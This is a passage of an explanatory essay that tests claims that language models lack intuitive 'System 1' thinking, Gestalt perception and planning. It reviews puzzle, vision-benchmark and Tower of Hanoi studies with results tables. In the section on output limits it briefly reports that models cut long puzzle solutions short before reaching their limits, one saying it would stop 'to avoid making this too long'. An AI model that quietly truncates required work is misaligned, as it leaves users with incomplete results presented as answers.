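| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

The smallest models mostly gave answers that made no sense, such as "a lot". Babbage and curie answered more puzzles correctly than the far more capable davinci-003, but apparently by accident, since nearly all their correct answers were to widget puzzles, which a model can solve by repeating the number that appears most often in the question. As the models became better at understanding the puzzles, they gave the intuitive wrong answer more often, and davinci-003 gave it considerably more often than people did.

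Weak arithmetic does not explain this. The tempting answer to a lily-pad puzzle about 60 days also requires a calculation, halving 60. The researchers also tested the models on questions that need no arithmetic but contain a false assumption. The classic example is "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", when it was Noah who took them. If a model missed the error, the researchers reset it and asked separately for the relevant fact. They counted the original answer as a tempting error only if the model answered this second question correctly, which is a good control for ignorance. Davinci-003 still missed the error in 72% of these questions, compared with 64% for people.

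The ChatGPT models did much better on both kinds of task, partly because they usually wrote out their reasoning, which the earlier models did only when prompted. When Hagendorff and colleagues told davinci-003 to use algebra, its rate of tempting but wrong answers fell from 80% to 29%. Its accuracy rose by less, from 5% to 28%, because it often got the algebra wrong.

Written reasoning can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers told the ChatGPT models to give the shortest possible answer with no explanation, ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before. ChatGPT-4 fell from 95% correct to 88%, and gave the trap answer 10% of the time instead of never. Both still did much better than people. By the usual interpretation of the test, these models had either deliberated without writing anything down or acquired better intuitions, and the researchers favoured the second explanation.

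Their results also weaken the claim that language models have only System 1. Kosinski may be right that a model produces every word by a kind of intuition, but a model that writes out its reasoning can build on what it has already written. A long series of quick steps can then achieve what slow thought does. People may reason in a similar way. When you multiply 27 by 14 on paper, you recall at once that four sevens are 28, and most of the effort goes into doing the steps in order and keeping track of the results. If deliberation in people is made of quick steps too, then the quickness of each step in a model does not show that the model can't deliberate.

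### Had the models seen the puzzles before?

The bat-and-ball problem appears in textbooks, popular psychology and many web pages, usually with the answer. A model that outputs "5 cents" may be repeating that answer from memory. Earlier researchers tested GPT-3 on Frederick's three puzzles word for word, so they could do little to rule this out, and three items were too few for a meaningful statistical comparison.

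Changing the numbers and objects in a puzzle doesn't rule out that a model has learned a recipe for solving it. Hagendorff and colleagues tested how easily davinci-003 could learn one by putting solved puzzles of the same type before each question. Accuracy rose from 2% to 92% after two examples on the widget puzzles, from 12% to 92% after seven on the lily-pad puzzles, and from 0% to 78% after 30 on the bat-and-ball puzzles. This order makes sense because the recipes get more complex, from "repeat the time" for widgets to "subtract one" for lily pads and "subtract, then halve" for bat and ball. The researchers accept that the ChatGPT models may have learned such recipes from similar puzzles in their training data. They think this is less likely for the questions with false assumptions, which vary much more. ChatGPT-4 got 88% of those right.

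Psychologists have the same worry about human test-takers. Some have asked whether the test is now too well known to be useful, while others have reported that repeated exposure makes little difference.

How much contamination matters depends on the claim under test. Learning from published puzzles does not undermine a test of whether language models have fast, learned responses, because people also acquire System 1 skills through practice. Contamination is a serious problem for the claim that a model can notice a trap that was not in its training data. A perturbation test would help test that claim. For example, the bat and ball puzzle could be changed so that the bat costs $1.00, rather than $1.00 more than the ball, while the total stays at $1.10. The ball then does cost 10 cents, and a model that has only learned to avoid that answer will give "5 cents".

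### A model that switches during training

Hagendorff and colleagues compared finished models, while Wen, Wu and colleagues followed models through training in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (September 2026). They used OLMo3, whose developers release the training data and saved copies of the model from many points in training. They tested versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, before any training to follow instructions.

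They wrote 200 variants of each of Frederick's three puzzles, with different objects and numbers, and asked the model for only the number. They then compared the probabilities the model assigned to the correct answer and the tempting one. This measures the model's preference directly and avoids a common auxiliary factor, since early copies of a model may fail to state an answer in a usable form.

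Once it had trained for long enough, the 32-billion-parameter model switched back and forth between tempting and correct answers, rather than gradually moving from the tempting ones to the correct ones. The 7-billion-parameter model mostly kept giving the tempting answers on the bat-and-ball and lily-pad puzzles.

The same instability appeared in the study's other tests. In one, the model sees worked sums whose answers happen to run 1, 2, 3 and so on, and then gets a sum that breaks the sequence. The 32-billion-parameter model was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady throughout, and a single further training step barely changed its answers, so the swings were not general noise. Wen and colleagues suggest that shallow patterns and more general procedures compete for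 limited room in the network, and that recent training data may determine which the model uses.

A critic who tested one copy of the model and a defender who tested another could reach opposite conclusions, both from sound experiments. This is a problem for the view that a model either has or lacks a faculty. The larger model gave correct answers more often, but still not reliably.

Wen and colleagues call the tempting answers System 1 thinking and the correct ones System 2. These labels need care because the model wrote no reasoning in either case. Both kinds of answer are System 1 if that means answering at once. If System 2 means avoiding the tempting answer, the model sometimes did so without any of the visible slowness that people associate with deliberation.

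The labels would not fit harder problems any better. Suppose a model, without writing anything down, solved a problem that takes people several minutes of concentration. The task belongs to System 2 by Kahneman's criterion of mental effort, but the model's answer would be quick and automatic, like System 1. The model might have memorised a relevant shortcut, or its layers might carry out a short calculation, as the chess networks sometimes do. In people, speed, lack of effort and simple association usually go together, so one label can cover them all, but a language model can have some of these traits without the others.

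### Which part of System 1 is missing?

The claim that language models lack System 1 is false if it means that they can't give fast, automatic answers or that they never use shortcuts. Besides the evidence from puzzles, Sun cites an experiment in which a language model, like people, reasoned more accurately when the logically correct conclusion was also believable. Believability would not affect the accuracy of a system that only followed rules of logic.

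Ziabari and colleagues' complaint still holds as a narrower claim about switching. Models can answer with or without step-by-step reasoning, but people switch between the two as the situation demands. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* that training and settings mostly determine how much a model reasons. A model that always reasons at length has an inefficient habit, but this doesn't show that it lacks the capacity for quick answers.

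These experiments mostly don't test Kahneman's version. A model can halve a price difference without being able to predict how bats and balls behave when thrown. But some evidence suggests that models can learn from text alone part of what people learn by perception. In research that Sun describes, a text-only model judged how similar colours were from their computer codes, and its judgements correlated with people's at between 0.6 and 0.9. That is impressive for a system that has never seen a colour, but it concerns how things look, and Kahneman's worry was about causation.

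The puzzles do not test bodily feeling either. If a gut feeling requires a body, language models lack it by definition, and the interesting question is what they fail to do as a result. Expert recognition is easier to test, and there is at least one good example of it in a neural network that plays chess, though that network is not a general language model.

### How firm are the two systems in people?

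Kahneman said that the two systems were "not my idea", as flyingpenguin's *Kahneman Himself Clarifies Thinking Systems 1 and 2* reports, and he thought the word "system" misleading but useful. He never claimed to have discovered two parts of the brain. Theories of this kind go back to at least the 1980s, and they define the two kinds of thinking differently. In Sun's theory, implicit processes are approximate and spread information across many units, while explicit ones are precise and use symbols, and neither is defined by speed. Kahneman titled his remarks at the 2020 debate "System 1 is not non-symbolic", according to the organisers' page, *AI Debate 2* (2020). If fast thinking also uses symbols, then Sun and Kahneman divide thinking differently, and a model could have System 1 by one definition but lack part of it by the other.

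Critics also dispute the popular view that System 1 proposes "10 cents" and System 2 sometimes corrects it to "5 cents". Jarrett (2016) describes experiments suggesting that people can reason logically by intuition alone, and that they rarely use deliberation to overrule their intuitions. If so, many people who answer "5 cents" may have thought of it immediately. A correct answer would then be poor evidence of deliberation in people or models, and it would be less surprising that some models solved the puzzles without writing out their reasoning.

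In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation for the data that psychologists usually cite as evidence for two systems of thinking. They model a person as something like a language model, which acts by completing patterns. In their model, habits come from patterns stored in long-term memory, while deliberate behaviour comes from attending to explicit rules in the present context. This is a theory rather than an experimental refutation of the two-system view. But if it is right, one mechanism produces both kinds of thinking, and it makes little sense to ask which of two mechanisms a language model lacks.

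An experiment with AI shopping agents shows that the outward pattern reveals little about the mechanism. Halimeh and colleagues ran 3,600 agents, built on six recent models from three companies, in a simulated grocery shop, with reasoning either turned off or set high. Some agents saw a preselected product, which is supposed to influence people automatically, and others saw a social cue, which is supposed to work through reflection. On average, more reasoning made the agents less susceptible to the preselected product and more susceptible to the social cue.

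This pattern fits the two-systems theory fairly well, except for the common assumption that more deliberation makes a decision-maker harder to sway. But it appeared in language models, which, as Halimeh and colleagues stress, have none of the cognitive architecture the theory describes. If the pattern can arise without two systems, finding it in people is weaker evidence that people have them.

Dual-process theory is a reasonable way to sort tasks but a weak basis for claiming that language models lack a faculty. Anyone who says they lack System 1 assumes that speed, intuition, expertise and a sense of how the world works belong to a single faculty that a machine can have or lack, and psychologists have not established this even for people. A critic who thinks models can't anticipate what happens when a glass rolls off a table should make that specific claim. It would be easier to test and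 would still stand if psychologists abandoned the theory.

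## Gestalt perception in models that see images

Critics also say that AI models lack Gestalt perception, the ability to see separate elements as one organised whole, as when scattered black patches suddenly look like a dog. This claim is easier to test than claims about System 1, because psychologists have studied Gestalt perception for a century. Max Wertheimer, a founder of Gestalt psychology, described laws of perceptual grouping in 1923. For example, we tend to group marks that are close together or similar in colour, and we see dots placed along a circular path as a circle.

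Taken literally, the claim applies only to vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. People also use it loosely, to say that a model does not "grasp the whole" of a text or a situation. Dreyfus's perspicuous grouping covered both senses, since he applied it to chess positions as well as paintings. The two versions need separate tests. A model might miss the dog because of how it processes images, which would have no bearing on how well it understands a novel.

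Testing the looser claim would require texts whose overall meaning no single sentence reveals. Suppose a letter of recommendation praises a surgeon's punctuality and neat handwriting and mentions nothing else. Every sentence is favourable, but the letter as a whole is damning. Researchers would ask the model whether the writer thinks the hospital should hire the surgeon and, as a matched control, how the letter describes the surgeon's punctuality. As a perturbation test, they could add a sentence about the surgeon's excellent operations, which should change the answer to the first question. If models passed the control but missed the overall message in many new letters of different kinds, the looser claim would have real support, which experiments with pictures cannot provide.

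### Reification, emergence, invariance and multistability

Wertheimer's laws overlap, so they are awkward categories for a test. *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) instead uses four broader properties of perception.

Reification is seeing form that the image doesn't contain. If someone covers a few strokes in a line of Chinese characters, a reader can often fill them in and read the phrase. Emergence is seeing a whole that none of the parts shows on its own. One picture in the benchmark is made of rows of typed symbols, denser in some places than others, and looks like a cow from a distance.

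Invariance is recognising something despite a change in its appearance, such as text in a mirror or a famous face in an abstract portrait. Multistability means that an image has more than one stable interpretation, like the well-known drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. The benchmark uses this term for hidden pictures, such as one in which white ornaments on a bench under cherry trees also spell "Faith".

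Some of these tasks require more than Gestalt perception, or something else altogether. A reader can decipher mirrored text one letter at a time, without seeing any larger whole. Naming the person in an abstract portrait requires already knowing the face.

### From pixels to patches

A vision-language model first passes an image through an encoder, a network that cuts the image into small square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a vector. An image of 512 by 512 pixels gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches of that size. In the common transformer type of encoder, each layer updates every patch's vector with information from the others, so a vector can come to describe more than its own patch. A small network called a projector then converts the vectors into a form that the language model can process together with the words of the question.

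Developers train many image encoders to match images with written descriptions. Zhou, Zheng and Zhao (2025) argue in *TopoPerception* that this training can discard global structure that is hard to describe in words. In most models, the encoder also finishes processing the image before the language model processes the question. If the encoder has dropped the faint outline of a word, the language model cannot recover it through reasoning.

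Cutting an image into patches doesn't in itself prevent grouping. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025) reports that encoders trained to reconstruct missing parts of images developed internal activity consistent with Gestalt laws, including the completion of contours that an image only implies. On a test of sensitivity to global structure, some encoders trained without human labels did better than people. Further training to classify images weakened this sensitivity, so it seems to depend heavily on what an encoder learns to do.

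### The GestaltBench results

Of the benchmark's 3,613 images, 2,813 belong to 12 families of Gestalt tasks and 800 are ordinary animal photographs that serve as a reference family. Each model had one attempt per image, with a prompt that described how the image was made and what kind of answer to give. The prompt for hidden words, for example, included an instruction to view the image as if from a distance or while squinting. A program checked whether the response contained the right answer and gave no partial credit. Seven people each answered 60 questions from a sample of 120.

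The models averaged 18.68% across the 12 families, and the best of them, GLM-5V-Turbo from the Chinese company Z.AI, reached 29.69%. People averaged 66.43%. On the reference family, the models averaged 78.39%. Results differed greatly between families:

| Family | Average of 11 models | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reification* | | | |
| Chinese text with covered strokes | 29% | 78% | 63% |
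| Chinese idiom fused into one character, easy | 0% | 1% | 63% |
| Chinese idiom fused into one character, hard | 1% | 8% | 43% |
| *Emergence* | | | |
| Animal drawn in typed symbols | 14% | 47% | 69% |
| Animal in black and white patches | 77% | 88% | 71% |
| Figure in coloured dots | 24% | 47% | 66% |
| Phrase split between text and its shadow | 30% | 79% | 77% |
| *Invariance* | | | |
| Mirrored text | 29% | 79% | 37% |
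| Abstract portrait | 3% | 8% | 57% |
| *Multistability* | | | |
| Word hidden in a scene | 5% | 8% | 83% |
| Phrase hidden in a scene | 10% | 18% | 89% |
| Animal hidden in a scene | 2% | 5% | 80% |

The 11 models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5; Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.5 Flash; Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus; GLM-5V-Turbo; Meta's Llama 4 Maverick; LLaVA-NeXT-110B; and Mistral Large 3. They included no version of Claude and none of the newest models, such as GPT-6 and Gemini 4, so the scores may already be out of date.

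A model might score low on hidden animals because, for example, it does not know the animals or phrases its answers in a way the program rejects. The ordinary photographs in the reference family make such explanations unlikely for the animal tasks. They are a properly matched control for only two families, the typed symbols and the black and white patches, because Pu and colleagues made those pictures from the same photographs. They do not test whether a model can read Chinese idioms or recognise celebrities. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 read all 107 mirrored English sentences but none of the 107 mirrored Chinese phrases, and they scored zero on the three reification families, which are all in Chinese. Ordinary Chinese text would have been a useful control.

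The two matched families give opposite results. Models recognised few animals in typed symbols, but they did slightly better than people on the black and white patches, and six models did better on the patches than on ordinary photographs. That last comparison makes the models look a little better than they are, because the researchers had discarded the patch pictures that people could not recognise. Still, the patch pictures are the most similar in the benchmark to the textbook dog, and models that could not group patches into a whole should fail on them.

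The models' rankings in the 12 families barely agreed, with an average correlation of 0.16. If a single faculty explained success in all the families, the rankings should be similar. GPT-4o did best on the typed symbols, while GLM-5V-Turbo, the best model overall, recognised none of those 321 animals and described the cow as a person with long hair. Some of this disagreement is noise, because in several families nearly every model scored close to zero.

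Newer models did not reliably score higher. GPT-4o averaged 21.55%, GPT-5.1 22.25% and GPT-5.5 15.57%. On the typed symbols, accuracy fell from 44.55% for GPT-5.1 to 0.93% for GPT-5.5, although both recognised about 79% of the ordinary photographs. The drop seems more likely to reflect a change in how GPT-5.5 processes images or approaches such pictures than the loss of a faculty, but OpenAI has not published enough about the two models for outsiders to tell.

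### Accuracy and human-like errors

A model can name an object correctly without seeing it as people do. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, August 2026) compared 15 vision encoders and 30 larger models with human participants from earlier experiments. The larger models included versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, up to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The four tasks were to name an object from its black silhouette, choosing from 16 options; to pick the odd one out of three colours; to pick the odd one out of three photographed objects; and to count the groups of same-coloured points on a chart. The encoders cannot answer in words, so the researchers compared their vectors directly or trained a simple readout on them.

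The silhouettes allow the most informative comparison, because ten people had named them too and their individual answers are public. People were right 71.9% of the time, and 34 of the 45 models did better. Athreya and Malladi then checked whether the models made mistakes on the same images as people, using the measure

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is how often a model and a person are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is how often this would happen by chance, given their accuracies. The correction for chance is needed because two observers who are each right 95% of the time will agree on 90.5% of images even if their errors are unrelated. A κ of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and pairs of people average 0.489.

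Only four of the 34 models that were more accurate than people also reached this human level of agreement: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.6 had the highest κ, 0.589. The later Opus 4.7 was somewhat more accurate, but its κ was only 0.329. These values are imprecise because there were only 80 silhouettes, but across all 45 models, accuracy was a poor predictor of how human-like a model's errors were.

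This difference does not show that the other 30 models lack Gestalt perception. A system could group elements very well and still have trouble with different images than people do, and treating every difference from people as a deficiency would be mechanistic chauvinism. Filled silhouettes show that a model can recognise an object from its overall shape, without texture or inner detail, but they are a weak test of completing a broken figure because their outlines have no gaps to close.

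With the photographs, by contrast, seven small open models, with up to 8 billion parameters, did no better at finding the odd object than if they had always named the same position. The encoder CLIP, on its own, agreed with people's choices about half the time, while LLaVA-1.5, a language model built on a version of CLIP, agreed only 32% of the time. Useful information about similarity therefore seems to have reached the encoder without affecting the answers. CLIP had an easier task, though, because it received the three photographs separately, whereas LLaVA received them in one image.

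### Does a larger language model help?

Many developers enlarge a model's language part but keep nearly the same encoder, so researchers can study the effect of the language part fairly directly. In *The Perceptual Observatory Characterizing Robustness and Grounding in MLLMs*, Anvekar, Bardoliya and colleagues (2025) showed such models a celebrity's face and asked which of four pictures was of the same person. In the harder version, the matching picture was a stylised image that kept the layout of the face but changed its appearance.

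On these stylised faces, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL was right 23% of the time with 3 billion parameters, 10% with 7 billion and 32% with 72 billion. Guessing would give 25%. Google's Gemma 3 improved more steadily, from 26% with 4 billion parameters to 43% with 27 billion, but people scored above 95% on the suite's tasks. Enlarging the language component helped in some cases but left accuracy far below that of people. None of these studies tested the effect of enlarging the image encoder, so the results do not show that scaling the whole system would fail.

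### A test of global structure

A model can guess what an ordinary picture shows from one detail, such as an elephant's trunk. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by using topology, the branch of mathematics that studies properties such as whether a figure is all in one piece. A model cannot determine that from any small region of the picture. They generated maze-like images of three topological types and asked the same multiple-choice question about each, so the wording contained no clue to the answer. The images were too numerous and too random for a model to have memorised them.

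The easiest level had 300 images of 29 by 29 pixels. Seven models released in 2024 and 2025 took the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with 33.3%, and OpenAI's o3 did worst with 12%. There were five options, but only three were ever correct. Random guessing would score 20%, and always choosing the same one of those three would score 33.3%. The models chose their answers in nearly the same proportions whichever type of image they received, so they were hardly using the images.

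In each company's group of models, the stronger reasoners scored lower. Zhou and colleagues suggest that reasoning in words may interfere with perception, but there is a simpler explanation in their error analysis. If a model's answers don't depend on the image, its score depends only on which letters it favours, and o3 strongly favoured option A, which was never correct. The trend therefore doesn't show that o3 saw less than GPT-4o.

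The models clearly failed the task, but it is harder to say why. The researchers compared the models with chance but not with people, who may also have to trace the lines of a maze bit by bit instead of seeing at a glance how they connect. The images were also only 29 pixels a side, so each covers fewer than four full patches of 16 by 16 pixels unless the software enlarges it first. Repeating the test with larger copies of the same images would show whether their small size caused the failure.

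### Why models miss hidden pictures

The largest gaps between people and models are on pictures hidden in scenes, and resolution is part of the reason. *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) tested 11 models on 112 images that hid either text or an object. When asked directly, no model found more than 5.4% of either kind, and telling the models to zoom or adjust the contrast made almost no difference. Shrinking the images to between 32 and 128 pixels raised accuracy to between 91% and 100%. Shrinking removes fine detail but leaves large letters and shapes visible, much as stepping back from a picture does for people.

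Shrinking the image works less well on other pictures. In *ControlTrace*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 6,000 pictures with hidden content of varying strength. Shrinking them raised the accuracy of one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 3% to 54% on words but only from 6% to 19% on shapes. On the faintest shapes, its accuracy was 2.8%. *Now You See the Hate* (2026) reports that no single filter reveals every hidden figure, and that combining several altered views works better than shrinking alone.

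Liu and colleagues also trained a small separate network to recover the hidden pattern from a scene. When they gave its output to the same unchanged vision-language model, accuracy on shapes rose to 60%, so the model could recognise many of the shapes once they had been separated from the background. A critic would take this as evidence that the model lacks Gestalt perception, because separating a figure from its background is a central part of that faculty and the model needed another network to do it.

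In *Position*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Tsinghua University and elsewhere traced a model's failure in a similar test to its encoder. They trained different parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on pictures with hidden text, none of which the model had read at first. Training only the language part left its accuracy at 0%, whereas training only the encoder raised it to 86.7%. They obtained similar results with distorted 3D letters and figures made of coloured dots.

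Gao and colleagues blame the design of current models, in which the encoder finishes before reasoning begins. But their experiment suggests more strongly that the encoder was trained the wrong way, since the retrained model had the same design and read most of the hidden words. They reply that the improvement did not carry over to pictures in other visual styles, so the encoder had learned particular patterns rather than a general skill. Liu and colleagues trained a network that had a similar weakness. It beat an earlier method on three of five techniques for making the pictures, but its accuracy was only 4.8% on one of the five, which used a different network to embed the pattern in the scene.

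Too little training on images that test Gestalt perception is a good explanation for a model's failures on any one kind of image. It is still unknown whether broader training would produce a general ability. Grid puzzles cannot be used to test this, because a model can receive a grid as text and bypass the image encoder.

Too little reasoning is a less likely explanation. Gao and colleagues gave 15 models 32 attempts at each picture, and even the best averaged only 0.4%. Models trained to reason did no better than the others. Anvekar and colleagues found that switching on a model's "thinking" mode improved its results on clean images but made it worse at finding on an altered face what it had located on a clean one. All these models date from 2025 or earlier. GestaltBench tested newer models but limited each response to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut short their reasoning on the hardest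 pictures, so its results don't rule out this explanation for them.

Answer format explains little of the gap between people and models on hidden words. Pu and colleagues also tried a CAPTCHA-style task, which shows nine pictures and asks for every one that contains a given word or animal. People chose exactly the right set in 96% of the challenges with hidden words, while GLM-5V-Turbo, Qwen3.7-Plus and GPT-5.5 failed all of them. The same three models beat people on the black and white animals, so they could do the selection task. There were only four challenges of each type, but the pattern matches the main results.

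Knowledge of words can also make a model's vision look better than it is. When Liu and colleagues replaced hidden words with anagrams, accuracy fell by 23 to 35 points, depending on the method. A model that makes out "HOU_E" can guess the missing letter, but it can't do this with a random string. People also use their knowledge of words this way, but a test of perception should include strings that nobody can guess.

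None of these studies shows what a current model can do when it can crop, shrink and filter an image itself. GestaltBench allowed no tools. Gao and colleagues say that tools only supplement a model's perception and do not amount to seeing. But people also step back, squint and turn a page to the light, and nobody takes this as evidence that they lack Gestalt perception. A test of a claim about the whole system, rather than the bare model, should allow such tools.

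### A missing faculty or a weak component?

A critic could call this distinction artificial, because human grouping also depends on the visual system, so having a poor encoder may be what it means for a machine to lack Gestalt perception. This is reasonable for particular models, since those that could not find a word until someone shrank the picture did lack something that most people have. But a critic who claims that every model of this design lacks the faculty must explain why retraining one component was enough to produce the ability on at least some kinds of picture.

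Tests of transfer could help show whether a model lacks the faculty or has a faulty component. Researchers would need many kinds of picture that have little in common except that the viewer must group their parts, along with control questions about the same lines, dots and colours. They would train a model on some kinds and test it on the rest, at several resolutions and with image tools. They would also check whether a simple classifier could identify the hidden figure from the encoder's vectors. If it could, and the model answered the control questions correctly but failed on every new kind of picture however much it trained on the others, that would be strong evidence of a missing faculty. If a better encoder or a tool that shrinks the image brought the model close to human accuracy on the new kinds as well, the fault would lie in a component.

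Models succeed with silhouettes and black and white patches, so the general claim that they cannot see wholes is too broad. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that models up to about mid-2026, without image tools, are very poor at finding a large figure hidden in a detailed scene. The simplest way to challenge this claim would be to give the pictures with hidden words to one of the newest models and let it shrink them itself.

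## Step-by-step reasoning and planning

A model can read a puzzle correctly and still be unable to solve it. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues have argued this since 2022, when they published *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*. Planning here means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. In 2024 they argued that language models can't plan on their own but can help other software plan, and they described what AI research had built as a "giant pseudo System 1". *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence* (Riedmiller, 2025) defends that description on theoretical grounds and argues that intelligence also needs something like System 2.

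Kambhampati's group also built PlanBench, a set of planning problems that researchers still use. In its best-known domain, Blocksworld, the solver restacks up to five blocks, one at a time. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules but disguises the names. A solver that follows the rules should do equally well on both. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) notes that some early models solved none of the disguised problems. This is good evidence that those models relied on familiar words.

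Two papers from Apple then made the claim widely known. The first, in 2024, concerned school arithmetic, and the second, in 2025, concerned puzzles.

### Oliver's kiwis

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) defined reasoning as the use of logical steps to reach a new goal, a definition meant to exclude memorised solutions. By that definition, the proofs of open conjectures that models have since produced count as reasoning. The researchers took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of school arithmetic, replaced the names and numbers with blanks, and filled in each template 50 times. They also wrote longer versions with extra conditions, and versions with a statement that sounds relevant but isn't.

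In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

The paper covers 25 models. These are the scores of five, in per cent:

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant statement |
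|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that models were copying reasoning steps from their training data. Their tests with new names and numbers are weak evidence for this, because the changes barely affected the best models, and the researchers concede that the differences are not significant under their critics' statistical assumptions. Adding irrelevant statements had a much larger effect. The models may have tried to use these statements because school problems rarely include irrelevant details. A pupil might also wonder what to do with the information that some kiwis are small, but the paper has no human comparison group. The researchers also gave two small models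 eight worked examples in which the right solution ignored such a detail, and neither improved. This suggests that a mistaken expectation about school problems doesn't explain those two models' errors well.

Nobody seems to have published results for 2026 models on these problems. Even in 2024, though, the irrelevant statement lowered the score of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, by about 15 points, compared with 32 for GPT-4o. Changes in wording alone now seem to have little effect on short problems. *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026) reports that GPT-5 judged 255 of the 256 classical syllogisms correctly when they were in ordinary words, and all 256 when long random symbols replaced the words.

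### Four puzzles that grow

In the second Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used four puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules, and checked every move with a simulator. In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The fourth puzzle, Blocks World, is a version of Blocksworld.

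They compared models that reason in writing with closely related models that don't, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and gave each model 25 attempts at every puzzle size. On the smallest puzzles, the models without written reasoning did as well or better. Written reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, both kinds of model scored close to zero. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks.

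Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models also wrote less, although they were well below their output limits. Giving them the algorithm, so that they only had to carry it out, didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made over 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. Shojaee and colleagues inferred that current methods may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

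### Output limits and impossible crossings

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days and was largely written by Claude Opus. It objected that the models had too little room to write out long solutions. At ten tokens per move, a 13-disk solution takes about 82,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. But an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550, so the limit cannot explain a collapse at eight disks, as Lawsen accepts. The fallback explanation is that models cut long answers short before reaching the limit, as when one wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

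Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models made wrong moves long before the end. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested this by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time from the position it had reached. The model still failed at around eight disks, even though each answer was short. Two copies working together did worse, mostly because they moved disks back and forth without making progress. Output limits therefore don't explain the main Hanoi result.

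Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and in a small number of trials they nearly always succeeded. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, and they compare a model with tools to a student who uses software in an integration exam. That is a fair reason to test models without tools. Still, a model that writes the right program has the method available in some form, so it may fail to list the moves correctly because it has trouble carrying out the method.

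The objection about River Crossing invalidates the results on the larger puzzles. A three-person boat can take at most five pairs across, but Shojaee and colleagues originally used it for six or more pairs and counted every failure on these impossible puzzles against the models. They have since dropped those puzzles, and point out that models already failed with three pairs, where the solution takes 11 crossings.

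Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable river crossings, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That puzzle requires little planning, because two pairs can row over, one pair can bring the boat back, and they can repeat this until everyone is across, without anyone leaving their own agent. This takes 197 crossings. Gemini had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences work. It easily solved puzzles with a boat for two, the size used in the three-pair puzzle that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed.

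### How small errors add up

To move the largest of n disks, you must first move the other n − 1 out of the way and then move them back on top. The number of moves is therefore M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Ten disks need 1,023 moves.

Suppose a solver gets each move right with probability p, that errors are independent, and that one error ruins the solution. The chance of a perfect solution is then p raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1:

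| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% | 66% |

A Tower of Hanoi solver with 99% accuracy per move does fairly well with five disks and essentially never succeeds with ten. On a graph of whole puzzles solved, this looks like the failure of a faculty, though the solver's accuracy per move hasn't changed. Improvement can be misread in the same way. If a new model makes a tenth as many errors per move, its score with ten disks rises from almost zero to 36%, and people may conclude that it has acquired the ability to plan.

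This calculation is a useful warning, but it doesn't fit Apple's results very well. If first errors come around move 40, about one move in 40 is wrong, and a solver with that error rate would fail more than half of five-disk puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. First errors also came earlier with twelve disks than with ten, which a constant error rate would not produce. The models must have become less accurate per move as the puzzles grew.

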